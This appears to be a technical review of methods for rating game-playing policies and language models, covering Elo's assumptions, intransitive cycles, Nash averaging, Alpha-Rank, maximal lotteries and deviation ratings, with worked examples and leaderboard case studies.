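The combined leaderboard weights each episode by 1/N, where N is the number of recorded episodes of that game, so all ten games carry the same total weight. Without this weighting, poker (29,932 episodes) would have had more than three times the influence of chess (8,838).

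The scheduler played 61.7% fewer episodes than it would have if every pair had played up to its limit, which cut the cost of running the models from an estimated $3.81 million to $1.44 million. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used 95.6% of the episodes they were allowed, and pairs more than 500 points apart used 15.5%. The percentage saved depends on how high the limits were, and Plomecka and colleagues say they set them for operational reasons, not by statistical calculation. A more informative test replayed the scheduler on the records of an earlier, complete chess tournament with 18 models and 6,120 games. The scheduler used 1,462 games and put 1.1% of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with 2.1% when the same number of games was spread evenly. An even spread needed two and a half times as many games to match the scheduler's accuracy. Plomecka and colleagues ran this test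 only for chess.

Plomecka and colleagues report that the 61.7% figure also includes a counting error. In the two team games, the scheduler recorded each episode as four results, one for every pairing of a player on one team with a player on the other. The extra copies add no information, but they roughly halve the apparent uncertainty. A lead of one standard error, which warrants 84% confidence, would look like a lead of two, which warrants 98%, so the scheduler stopped some pairings too early. The saving was 61.9% in the eight unaffected games. For all ten games, Plomecka and colleagues put it at 53.3% or more if each episode counts once. In simulations of the two team games, correct counting also made the scheduler more accurate. For the word game, the share of supposedly settled pairs that were in the wrong order fell from 1.68% to 0.26%. The error did not affect the leaderboard's own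 fit, which counts every episode once.

### What one number per policy assumes

These ratings rest on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the log-odds of i beating j equal i's rating minus j's. If i wins with probability p, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 for an even pairing, about 1 for a 73% win rate and about 2 for 88%. One unit equals about 174 Elo points. Under this assumption, if A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A must lead C by exactly 2.

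This requires more than a clear order among the policies. In Lucca's hexfolk tournament, every program beat every program below it. Greedy-normal took 66.5% of the points against rule, a gap of 119 Elo points, and rule took 69.5% against lookahead, a gap of 143. Adding the two gaps gives a prediction that greedy-normal would take 82% against lookahead, but it took only 72%. With 200 games per pair, chance would produce a discrepancy this large only about one time in 25.

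When head-to-head results are not additive, a rating can even put the wrong policy first. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A wins every pairing, but its win rates total only 1.20, against 1.35 for B. A rating fitted to a tournament where every pair plays equally often must reproduce these totals, so it ranks B above A and predicts that B will beat A. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of tables like this one. The rating is a poor guide to who would win a match between A and B, though one could defend it on the grounds that B wins more games against this pool.

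Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Each policy wins 70% of its games against one opponent and 30% against the other, so all three average 50%. Only equal ratings reproduce those averages, and with equal ratings the formula predicts 50% for every pairing, which is 20 percentage points out each time. Playing more games makes the estimate of equal ratings more precise but doesn't correct the predictions. The confidence intervals on a leaderboard show how much the ratings would vary if the games were played again, so they can be very narrow even if the model describes the pairings badly.

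Balduzzi and colleagues computed Elo ratings for seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. In published results, they found a cycle among Zen and two AlphaGo versions, one with a value network (which judges positions) and one with a policy network (which suggests moves). They also propose Nash averaging as an alternative to Elo.

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo prediction |
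|---|---|---|
| Value-network version v. policy-network version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy-network version v. Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen v. value-network version | 60% | 42% |

In two of the three pairings, the program with the higher rating is the one that usually loses. No set of ratings could get all three pairings right, because the programs beat each other in a cycle and each would need a higher rating than the one it beats.

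Cycles also make ratings depend on the schedule. Take the three policies with 70% win rates again, and suppose that A and C never play each other. A 70% win rate corresponds to 147 Elo points, so the fit puts A 147 points above B and B 147 above C. It then predicts that A would beat C 84% of the time, but C would win 70% of games between them. If instead A and B never meet, B comes first and A last. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that for any fixed schedule that connects all the players, exactly one set of ratings balances the Elo updates on average. They also proved that if the true log-odds are not additive, at least two such schedules lead to different ratings, however many games the players complete.

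This matters for adaptive schedulers such as Game Arena's, which give some pairs more games than others. The scheduler's confidence in a pair's order depends partly on the two models' games against other opponents, and assumes that rating differences add up across opponents. It may therefore stop a pairing early even when the lower-rated model would usually have won. The chess test suggests that this does little harm in chess, but it is weak evidence about games where cycles are more common.

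Pooling several games into one rating further assumes that one number can describe a model's strength in all of them. On Game Arena's first leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less than 4 points apart, which predicts an almost even score. Yet Opus 5 won their matches in every board game except chess, while Sol won at bargaining and won 118 of their 200 poker episodes. On the later leaderboard, Opus 5 ranks eighth overall, sixth at checkers and 26th at chess. Plomecka and colleagues list the assumption of a single strength as a limitation of their method and publish separate ratings for each game.

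### Splitting results into transitive and cyclic parts

In a Bradley–Terry table, the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C, so one can measure how far a real table departs from the model. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced the method for use on ranking data in general, and Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to tournaments between policies.

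Write aᵢⱼ for the log-odds that i beats j. Then aⱼᵢ = −aᵢⱼ, and aᵢᵢ = 0. With n policies, the mean of row i is

rᵢ = (aᵢ₁ + aᵢ₂ + … + aᵢₙ) / n

The transitive part of each entry is the difference between two row means, rᵢ − rⱼ. Whatever is left over is the cyclic part:

cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − (rᵢ − rⱼ)

The row means add up to zero because every aᵢⱼ cancels against its aⱼᵢ. The entries of row i in the original table total n·rᵢ. The transitive entries in that row, rᵢ − rⱼ, also total n·rᵢ, because the rⱼ add up to zero. Every row of the cyclic part therefore adds up to zero, so no policy has an overall advantage in that part, and any lead over one opponent is offset by deficits against others.

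A second consequence is that the two parts do not overlap. Multiply each transitive entry by the matching cyclic entry and add up the products over the whole table. The terms with rᵢ contain the row sums of the cyclic part, and those with rⱼ contain its column sums. All of these are zero, so the total is zero. The squares therefore add up:

sum of aᵢⱼ² = sum of (rᵢ − rⱼ)² + sum of cᵢⱼ²

We can use this to calculate what share of a table is transitive. The cyclic part, cᵢⱼ, is also the mean of aᵢⱼ + aⱼₖ + aₖᵢ over all policies k, where each sum follows a loop from i to j to k and back to i. These sums are all zero for results that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

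Suppose A leads B by 2, B leads C by 1, and A and C are level. These leads correspond to win rates of about 88%, 73% and 50%. The row means are (0 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2/3 for A, (−2 + 0 + 1)/3 = −1/3 for B, and (0 − 1 + 0)/3 = −1/3 for C.

| Pair | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C over A | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum of squares | 5 | 2 | 3 |

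The transitive part makes up 40% of the sum of squares and puts A one unit ahead of both B and C. The cyclic part is a rock-paper-scissors pattern in which A leads B, B leads C and C leads A, each by 1.

The table contains no actual cycle, because C only draws level with A. A large cyclic part means that the margins don't add up, which can happen without a closed loop of winners. The transitive share also depends heavily on the pool. Adding a policy D that trails each of the others by 4, and so loses 98% of its games, raises the share from 40% to 93%, although nothing has changed among A, B and C. An organiser can make almost any tournament look well ordered by including a few very weak entrants.

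Elo ratings agree with row means exactly when the log-odds are additive. Otherwise, a Bradley–Terry fit matches each policy's total wins instead of its average log-odds. In the example, B and C have equal row means, but an Elo fit would place B above C because B's win rates have a slightly higher total (0.85 against 0.77).

Real tables cause two further difficulties. First, a pairing that one side always wins has infinite log-odds, so analysts have to replace the 100% with something slightly lower. *Capturing Intransitive Dominance in Tennis Forecasting* (2025) keeps its scores at least one millionth away from 0 and 1, which still allows log-odds of nearly 14, so one lopsided pairing can dominate the squared total of a small table. The paper measures intransitivity as the ratio of the cyclic part to the transitive part, so a value above 1 means that the cyclic part is larger, as in the example.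 Second, some pairings may be missing. If A and C have each played only B and D, the four may form a loop that contains no complete group of three. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* assigns such inconsistencies to a third component.

The split doesn't distinguish a real cycle from chance variation, because errors in the measured win rates go into both parts. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) instead uses a statistical model that adds a cyclic component to the Bradley–Terry model and estimates both the ratings and the cyclic component from the win–loss records.

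### How common cycles are

A simple way to look for cycles is to count groups of three in which each member beats the next. If no pair is tied, every longer cycle contains one of these, so a table without three-way cycles has a perfect order. A measure from Kendall and Smith, which Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, develop further, compares the number of three-way cycles, N, with the largest number possible. For an even number of players n it is

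ζ = 1 − 24N / (n³ − 4n)

For odd n, the denominator is n³ − n. A value of 1 means there are no cycles, and 0 means there are as many as possible.

Such counts are hard to interpret when each pair has played only once, because luck produces many cycles. If every game were a coin toss, a quarter of all groups of three would form a cycle. Even when there is a true order and the better player wins each game with probability p, the expected share of cycles is p(1 − p), which is 21% if p is 0.7. Twenty players form 1,140 groups of three, so at that rate one game per pair would produce about 239 cycles on average without any rock-paper-scissors relationship between the players.

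This casts doubt on one report of cycles among language models. In *Who is a Better Player*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran three round robins between 20 language-model players in each of five games, with each pair playing once per round robin. They counted an average of 93 win–loss loops in Gomoku, 79 in Reversi and 8 in chess, and took the loops as a sign that the models' play was unstable. But luck could easily produce this many loops among players with a fixed order. The low count for chess may not mean that the order is clearer there, because a drawn game cannot be part of a win–loss loop.

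Larger data sets show more reliably that results depart from Bradley–Terry. Tang and colleagues tested the model on eight collections of real results, including chess, Go, tennis, StarCraft and Hearthstone games and people's votes between language models. They fitted ratings to one part of each collection and checked whether those ratings improved predictions for the other part beyond what a Bradley–Terry fit to that part could achieve. If the model were right, the added ratings would contribute only noise. They improved predictions in all eight collections, with p-values of at most 0.001. This test rejects Bradley–Terry but doesn't show that there are cycles. Results without cycles can also fail it if the margins between players don't add up, and so might the changes over time that Tang and colleagues found in players' skill and in how opponents were matched.

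They then compared how well different systems predicted the next game. In tennis, Scrabble and StarCraft, ordinary Elo beat both a version that gives each player several numbers so that it can represent cycles and a method that simply uses each pair's past record. Elo did better because data was scarce. Most pairs of players in these collections have met rarely or never, and a system with more numbers to estimate makes larger errors while learning them. The Hearthstone collection has only 27 competitors, averaging more than 4,600 games each, and there both of the more flexible methods beat Elo by a small margin. Tournaments between policies can be much more like the Hearthstone data, because an organiser can have every pair play hundreds of games.

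Strong cycles seem to be rare among good chess players. Bertrand and colleagues analysed 4.7 million games from Lichess, an online chess site, in which one player was rated at least 2400 and the other at least 2200. When they kept only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times, their method found a fully transitive structure. In StarCraft II, the structure was less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games. Weaker cycles could still exist in chess, because their method identifies only the largest pattern in the table of results, and pairs who play each other that often are a small and unusual sample.

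### The spinning top

Cycles may also be more common at some levels of skill than at others. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that the games people enjoy playing look like a spinning top when height represents overall skill and width represents the extent of the cycles at that level. The shape is narrow at the bottom, because there are few ways to lose to everyone, and wide in the middle, where many styles of play beat some opponents and lose to others. It narrows again at the highest skill levels, because the strongest policies have few weaknesses for a particular style to exploit.

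Their argument includes a proof that very long cycles exist. In a game with enough moves, two players can use their opening moves to tell each other which strategy they are following, while both can still win. The players then look up in a shared list which of them is supposed to win, and play accordingly. The list can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. Tic-tac-toe allows any pattern among 47 strategies, and Go allows a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. But no one who wanted to win would play this way, so the proof shows that such cycles are possible, not how often they arise between serious players.

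For board games such as Connect Four and 3×3 Go, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 players per game from two standard search methods. They varied how far each player searched, to cover different skill levels, and added players that tried to lose. They then filled in the payoff matrix, computed its Nash equilibrium, grouped the policies in the equilibrium into a first cluster, and repeated the process with the rest. In rock-paper-scissors, the first cluster would contain all three throws, while in a game with a perfect order every cluster would contain a single policy. Cluster size therefore measures how much cyclic play there is at each skill level.

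In every game Czarnecki and colleagues tested that people play for fun, the clusters were largest at middling skill and smaller at both ends. They found the same pattern in StarCraft II, using policies saved during the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar. In Colonel Blotto, however, the clusters kept growing towards the top, because stronger players have to mix over more ways of dividing their troops. The results also depend on which policies are in the table, since a skill level with more distinct policies has room for a larger cluster, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling may not have been even.

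*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) looked for the same shape in human play, using more than a billion game records from Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server. The study sorted players into narrow rating bands, treated each band as one strategy, and averaged the results between each pair of bands, counting both colours equally. Three-way cycles and large clusters were most common at ratings between 1300 and 1700, which is also where most players are. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that cycles could be one reason many people get stuck at this level, since an improving player has to learn to deal with many different styles.

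This evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of games. A rating band averages over thousands of people with different styles, so a cycle between bands is not a cycle between individual players. Sanjaya and colleagues also count any average result above zero as a win, and neighbouring bands are almost evenly matched, so noise can easily reverse an entry. Where two bands had no games against each other, they used the result that the Elo formula predicts, and Elo predictions can never form a cycle among themselves. Missing games are probably most common for very high and very low ratings, so these substitutions may have made the top and bottom look narrower than they are.

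*JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the most extensive cycles again in the middle rating bands. Its table is similar and built from just over 10,000 human games. That is few for a whole table, so each entry must be a rough estimate.

Together, these studies make it likely that cycles concentrate at middling levels of skill in many popular games, although the evidence from human play is much less direct than the evidence from search programs. Middling skill here means the middle of the whole range from deliberate losing to perfect play. The middle of a leaderboard may be well above that, because a pool of only strong policies may lie entirely in the upper part of the range. Capable players can form cycles too, as the three Go programs did. On Game Arena's leaderboard, neighbouring models between 14th and 24th place are at most 9 points apart, which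 gives the higher-rated model an expected score of at most about 51%. With gaps that small, even a weak cyclic effect could make the lower-rated model the favourite.

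## Ratings that allow for cycles and duplicate opponents

Duplicate entrants can change a ranking even though no policy has changed. In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, so all three average 50%. Now suppose someone enters C′, a clone of C that matches C's win rates against A and B and wins half its games against C.

| | v. A | v. B | v. C | v. C′ | Average |
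|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 30% | 30% | 43% |
| B | 30% | – | 70% | 70% | 57% |
| C | 70% | 30% | – | 50% | 50% |
| C′ | 70% | 30% | 50% | – | 50% |

B now leads only because the opponent it usually beats appears twice. With ten copies of C, B would average 66% and A 34%. Elo ratings have the same problem. A fit to the table above puts B 70 points ahead of A and predicts that B would win 60% of their games, but it wins 30%.

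An entrant could add duplicates on purpose, since many copies of a policy it beats will inflate its rating, as Balduzzi and colleagues point out. Duplicates can also appear innocently, when a team enters several saved versions of one network. They can distort ratings even without a cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. An Elo fit to these results predicts that A beats C 78% of the time, which is already too low. With ten copies of B in the pool, the prediction drops to 63%.

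### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging as a remedy. It replaces the plain average over opponents with a weighted one and computes the weights from the results themselves. The input is a table of win rates for a two-player zero-sum game, and the calculation has five steps:

1. Convert every win rate to log-odds, so that 70% becomes about 0.85 and 30% becomes −0.85.
2. Treat the table as a game in which two players each choose a policy, and the row player's payoff is the log-odds for that pairing.
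3. Find the equilibrium mixtures of policies. A mixture is an equilibrium if no policy has a positive expected payoff against it.
4. If there are several, take the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is the most evenly spread.
5. Score each policy by its expected log-odds against that mixture. This score is its Nash average.

In the cycle with a clone, write a, b, c and c′ for the four weights. The expected payoffs against the mixture are:

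A: 0.85 (b − c − c′)

B: 0.85 (c + c′ − a)

C and C′: 0.85 (a − b)

None of these can be positive, so b ≤ c + c′ ≤ a ≤ b. All three quantities are therefore equal, so A and B each get a third of the weight, and C and its clone share the remaining third. Any split of that third is an equilibrium, but an even split has the greatest entropy, so the maximum-entropy weights are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Every policy scores zero against this mixture, as all three did before the clone was added.

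The top score is always zero. A policy that reaches it does as well as any policy in the pool can against an opponent who mixes optimally. When one policy beats all the others, it gets all the weight and is the only one to score zero. In the earlier example, where A beats both B and C 60% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, Nash averaging therefore ranks A first, whereas Elo ranks B first. But B and C tie despite B's record against C, because only games against A count and each wins 40% of those.

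Balduzzi and colleagues prove that when a policy is duplicated exactly, the copies share its original weight and nothing else changes. They also prove that if the log-odds are fully additive, the highest-rated policy gets all the weight and each other policy's score is its rating gap to that policy. They show that the weights are equal exactly when every row of log-odds averages zero, which means the table has only a cyclic part.

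The maximum-entropy rule is needed because scores can depend on which equilibrium the evaluator picks. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, A leads a weaker policy D by 3 in log-odds, and B leads D by 1. Any mixture of A and B is an equilibrium, and D's score against it can be anything from −3 to −1. The maximum-entropy rule weights A and B equally, so every evaluator with the same table gives D a score of −2.

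The same example shows a gap in the proof about clones. If a clone of A is added, the equilibrium with the most entropy gives each of the three tied policies a weight of one third, which moves D's score from −2 to −2.33. The proof shows that the old weights, with A's share split between A and its clone, are still an equilibrium, but not that they have the most entropy, and here they don't. Clone invariance holds when the equilibrium is unique apart from the split between clones, but exact ties between different policies can break it. Such ties are quite likely after ten games but unlikely after thousands.

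### Alpha-Rank

Alpha-Rank, which dates from 2019, ranks policies by an imagined process of evolution. Picture a population of m individuals that all use the same policy. Once in a while, one of them switches to another policy, and individuals then tend to copy whichever of the two earns more, until one of them has died out. If the newcomer earns u more than the incumbent, its chance of taking over the population is

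(1 − e^(−αu)) / (1 − e^(−mαu))

or 1/m if the two earn the same. The number α sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. These chances determine how often the population moves from each policy to each other one, and a policy's score is the share of time that the population spends on it in the long run. The top policy is therefore one that others often give way to and seldom displace.

In the original cycle, the population spends a third of its time on each policy. Suppose a policy's payoff is its wins minus its losses per game, with m = 50 and α = 1. A newcomer that wins 70% of games against the incumbent then has a 55% chance of taking over, and one that wins 30% has almost no chance. With the clone added, both C and C′ can displace A, but only A can displace B, and only B can displace C or C′ (apart from slow drift between the clones). The population therefore leaves A twice as fast as before.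 It spends 20% of its time on A, 40% on B and 20% on each copy of C, so alpha-Rank ranks B first for the same bad reason as the plain average.

Alpha-Rank is more general, because its input can be a payoff table for any number of players, with different payoffs and different policies in each role. Each role has its own population, and the process moves between combinations of policies by changing one role's policy at a time. For the two drivers on a narrow road, it spends half its time with both keeping left and half with both keeping right. Alpha-Rank needs no rule for choosing between these equilibria, but an evaluator has to choose α, and at α = 0 all policies would score the same.

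### Voting methods and maximal lotteries

Lanctot and colleagues treat evaluation as an election in which policies are the candidates and each game or task is a voter that ranks them. Because the method uses only these rankings, it can combine games scored on different scales, but it ignores how large each win was.

The voting rule determines what the top rank means. In approval voting, the winner is the policy that most often finishes among the first k. Copeland's rule ranks policies by how many others they beat in pairwise majorities. A policy that beats every other this way is a Condorcet winner. Copeland's rule always ranks it first, but approval voting may not. Approval voting does have population consistency, which means that if two sets of games separately produce the same winner, so does the combined set. No voting rule that returns a definite winner can guarantee both properties.

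A maximal lottery allows for cycles and duplicate opponents by returning probabilities instead of a definite winner. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) define the margin of i over j as i's wins minus its losses, divided by the number of games between them. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium of the game with these margins as payoffs, so no policy or mixture of policies beats it on average. The policies with positive probability form the top group. A Condorcet winner, if there is one, gets all the probability.

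The calculation is nearly the same as in Nash averaging, except that margins replace log-odds. In the cycle, every log-odds value of 0.85 becomes a margin of 0.4, and the weights don't change. Margins also avoid the infinite log-odds that arise when one side always wins.

To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues solve the game, remove the top group, and repeat with the remaining policies. In the earlier example where Nash averaging left B and C tied behind A, this procedure removes A and then finds that B beats C, so the ranking is A, B, C, which seems the only sensible one.

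They also tested whether voting methods predict results, using 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayals, played by 52,958 people on a website. For each of 50 random splits of the data, they ranked the players using about nine-tenths of the games and counted how many pairs finished in the opposite order in the remaining games. Copeland's rule made the fewest errors. Both it and approval voting (with k = 2 or 3) made significantly fewer errors than Elo, but Borda voting, which gives points for each place, made significantly more, so using a voting method does not guarantee better predictions. Game-theoretic methods would be impractical for a pool this large. A full payoff table would have more than 10³³ entries, and even the table of pairwise margins that a maximal lottery needs would have billions of cells, nearly all empty.

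### Deviation ratings for games with many players

Nash averaging doesn't extend easily beyond two-player zero-sum games. Other games can have many separate equilibria with different payoffs, and finding even one may be impractical. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids these problems by using a looser concept, the coarse correlated equilibrium. In this setup, a mediator draws a combination of policies, one for each player, from a known distribution. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain on average by ignoring the mediator and committing to one fixed policy.

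The input is a payoff table for any number of players with any payoffs. For a distribution σ over combinations, player p's deviation gain for a policy x is the average change in p's payoff from always playing x:

δₚ(x) = Σ σ(s) [Gₚ(x, s₋ₚ) − Gₚ(s)]

Here s is a combination of policies, s₋ₚ is the other players' policies in s, and Gₚ is player p's payoff. The algorithm chooses σ to make the largest deviation gain as small as possible. It then fixes the ratings of the policies that prevent this maximum from going any lower, and repeats the process for the remaining policies until all have ratings. Each round is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The ratings are unique, although several distributions may produce them.

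Suppose each driver gets 1 if both keep to the same side and −1 if they crash. The mediator tosses a coin and tells both to keep left or both to keep right, so each earns 1. A driver who always keeps left, whatever the mediator says, would crash half the time and earn 0 on average, so the deviation gain is −1. The same is true of always keeping right. No other distribution lowers the larger of the two gains, so both policies get a rating of −1.

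A top-rated policy is thus one that a player would lose the least by adopting unilaterally when everybody else follows the mediator. Marris and colleagues prove that adding an exact clone or a mixture of existing policies changes no rating. When a two-player zero-sum game has only one equilibrium, the ratings equal the Nash averages. In the example with a tie at the top, D gets −3 with or without a clone of A, so these ratings avoid the gap in Nash averaging's guarantee.

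Strangers, however, have no mediator to coordinate them. The tie between left and right is fair, but it doesn't show that a driver who keeps left will crash when meeting one who keeps right. Deviation ratings therefore can't replace cross-play scores in common-payoff games.

Marris and colleagues applied the method to language models' results on the 18 tasks of the LiveBench benchmark in August 2024. They built a three-player game in which two players each choose a model, a third chooses the task, and the payoff is the gap between the two models' scores. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B tied for first place, and each was particularly good at a different task. Elo and plain averages instead put the models in a single order, and their results were almost identical.

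They also tried using the ratings to improve a population of policies. Starting with eight random policies per player, they repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. Selecting by either average score or deviation rating moved the population closer to equilibrium in a zero-sum game, but only deviation ratings worked in a game that was not zero-sum. The experiment covered just these two small games, so it illustrates the approach more than it tests it.

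### Comparing training algorithms

The methods so far rate finished policies. Researchers often want to know instead which training algorithm is better, and one algorithm can produce very different policies from different random seeds. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, treat each algorithm as a single entrant that plays a randomly chosen one of its policies. Their procedure is:

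1. Train several policies with each algorithm, one per seed, and measure the payoffs for every pairing of policies.
2. For each algorithm, draw as many seeds as there are policies, with replacement, so that some seeds appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Average the payoffs over the drawn seeds to get a table of algorithm against algorithm.
4. Find the maximum-entropy equilibrium of this table and compute each algorithm's regret, which is how much less it earns against the equilibrium mixture than the best available algorithm does.
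5. Repeat from step 2 and report the spread of the results.

A regret of zero is best and means that no other algorithm in the table would have earned more against that mixture. Because step 1 pairs policies from different seeds, an algorithm whose runs settle on incompatible conventions gets a low payoff even against itself.

Li and Wellman compared 17 entrants, including three simple hand-written ones, using ten seeds for each. In the game, two players divide three kinds of goods, and each player's share can be worth up to 10 points. They simulated 20,000 games for every pairing of policies and sampled a million tables. They used one version of the game in which delay had no penalty, and another in which deals lost value each round and the talks could break off at any time.

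The same four algorithms had the lowest regret in both versions, in the same order, and three of them searched ahead during play. Average scores ranked the algorithms differently in the version without delay costs. One algorithm with search came third by average score but eighth by regret, while R-NaD, a self-play method without search during play, came sixth by average score and third by regret. Li and Wellman conclude that regret identifies robust algorithms better, because success against weak entrants can distort an average. That is plausible, but agreement between two versions of one game is weak evidence for it. The regrets could also change with the choice of equilibrium, because bargaining is not zero-sum and even the maximum-entropy equilibrium may not be unique.

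An algorithm with low regret isn't necessarily good for its partner, so Li and Wellman also multiply its payoff by that of its equilibrium opponent. One hand-written bargainer never accepts an offer and always asks for as much as possible. In the version without delay costs, its product was 6.6, compared with about 44 for the best algorithms.

### Rankings that depend on the context

A single equilibrium hides differences between settings. One policy may be best on open maps and another on narrow ones, or one language model may be best at mathematics and another at writing. In September 2026, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues introduced NashEval in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*. NashEval computes a separate top group for each context from a log of comparisons, each with a description of its context, such as the prompt or the task.

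Most contexts in such a log have comparisons between only a few entrants. NashEval first estimates a full table of margins for each context and corrects it using an estimate of how likely each comparison was to appear in the log. It then trains a model that takes a context and returns equilibrium weights, which avoids solving a new game for each context. The entrants with positive weight are the winners for that context.

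Ma and colleagues tested it on ten language models with 8,742 prompts, and on five trained driving agents in 256 variations of a highway simulator. Three artificial judges with different preferences supplied the comparisons. Exploitability here is the margin by which the best opponent beats the predicted mixture, averaged over contexts, so lower is better.

| Method | Language models | Driving agents |
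|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 0.380 | 0.066 |
| NashEval without the correction | 0.398 | 0.068 |
| Bradley–Terry by context, with a correction | 0.395 | 0.099 |
| One maximal lottery for all contexts | 0.423 | 0.105 |

The gain on the driving agents is substantial and comes almost entirely from allowing for both context and cycles, since the correction adds very little. On the language models, the gain is small and the predictions are still poor. A margin of 0.38 means a well-chosen opponent would win 69% of comparisons with NashEval's mixture. Ma and colleagues write that head-to-head results favour NashEval over all its competitors, but in their own figures an uncorrected Bradley–Terry model beat it on the language models by a margin of 0.014.

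### When payoffs are slightly wrong

The most serious practical objection to equilibrium methods is that a tiny change in the results can overturn the ranking. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example that works out roughly as follows. A beats B 82% of the time, and B beats C 82% of the time. If C wins 51% of its games with A, the three policies form a cycle. The equilibrium weights are about 49% for A, 1% for B and 49% for C, and all three tie for first place. If C instead wins 49%, a change of two games in a hundred, A beats both of the others and gets all the weight. B's score becomes its log-odds against A, which puts it far behind in last place even though none of its own results have changed.

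Balduzzi and colleagues can guarantee only a weaker kind of stability. If every entry in the table is within ε of its true value, no opponent can gain more than ε on average against the mixture computed from the table. This is useful to someone who wants a safe mixture of policies to play, but not to someone who wants to publish a ranking, who needs to know how uncertain the payoffs are.

Khalaf and colleagues found the same fragility when the mix of voters shifts, and proposed robust lotteries to address it. A robust lottery maximises the worst margin across a range of plausible tables instead of in a single table. They tested it on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two language models' answers, and grouped the votes by the language of the prompt. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most cautious robust lottery spread its probability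 over four models. Its win rate was higher in its worst language group and modestly lower in its best groups. The gap between win rates on the votes used for fitting and on new votes shrank from about 6 percentage points to 2. In a game tournament, the groups could be maps or starting positions.

NashEval prevents jumps by adding a penalty on uneven weights to the game. The equilibrium is then unique, and it moves by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the payoffs. But the penalty breaks clone invariance. In the four-policy example, a heavier penalty pushes all the weights towards a quarter, so C and its clone would together get close to half the total. Balduzzi and colleagues mention a similar trade-off for another smoothed version of the equilibrium.

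### Near-copies, and what a weight means

Duplicates are rarely exact in practice. Two saved versions of a network, or one model with two similar prompts, will differ a little, so the theorems about clones don't strictly apply. Suppose that C′ is one percentage point better than C against A and B, and wins 51% of its games with C. C′ is then better than C against every opponent, so C's weight in the maximal lottery drops from a third to zero. But C's expected result against the mixture falls only from 50% to 49%.

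Scores are therefore safer to publish than weights. Khalaf and colleagues also prove that adding copies that do no better than the original against any opponent leaves the weights of all other policies unchanged. The same argument works for ordinary maximal lotteries. The result covers older, weaker versions of a policy, but not a near-copy that is better against some opponents and worse against others.

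Weights also mislead when there are no duplicate policies. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%, the average win rates are 65% for A, 50% for C and 35% for B. The maximal lottery gives C two-thirds of the weight and A and B a sixth each. In a cycle of three, each policy's weight is proportional to the winning margin in the match between the other two, so C's weight is large because A beats B so often. A weight is how often a careful player should use a policy, not a measure of its skill. Alpha-Rank scores can be misread in the same way, since they are shares of time.

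Switching to scores gives a three-way tie in this example. Many people will find this unsatisfying because A averages 65% and B 35%. The defence is that A's advantage depends on meeting B often, and an opponent who chooses well will seldom play B. Li and Wellman argue more generally that results against obviously flawed opponents should count for less, because one is less likely to meet them. They add that an evaluator who has reason to expect particular flaws should measure performance against those. This seems right, so the choice between an average and an equilibrium depends on who the opponents will be.

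Equilibrium methods may also leave most of the data unused. Lanctot and colleagues applied Nash averaging to eight learning systems on 54 Atari games, treating the games as opponents. Only four games received any weight, and four systems tied for first place. After they added human scores and a random player, the human replaced one of the four at the top, and only one of the four games kept any weight. All nine voting methods they tried ranked Rainbow first among the original eight systems, and Rainbow still beat every other entrant in pairwise comparisons after the additions. Balduzzi and colleagues regard giving weight to only some tasks and players as a strength, since organisers can include easy tasks and weak players without biasing the result. They concede that it also prevents users from choosing the weights.

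The table compares the methods as ways to rank policies. "Beats every other" refers to pairwise results, and the last column gives the effect a small error in the payoffs can have.

| Method | Games covered | Exact clones change nothing else | Policy that beats every other comes first | Effect of small errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Any | No | No | Small |
| Elo or Bradley–Terry | Two-player, win or loss | No | No | Small |
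| Nash averaging | Two-player zero-sum | Yes, barring exact ties between different policies | Yes | Can be large |
| Alpha-Rank | Any number of players | No | Yes, if α is large enough | Small, unless α is large |
| Copeland's rule | Any with an order of finish | No | Yes | Can be large |
| Maximal lottery | Any with pairwise results | Yes | Yes | Can be large |
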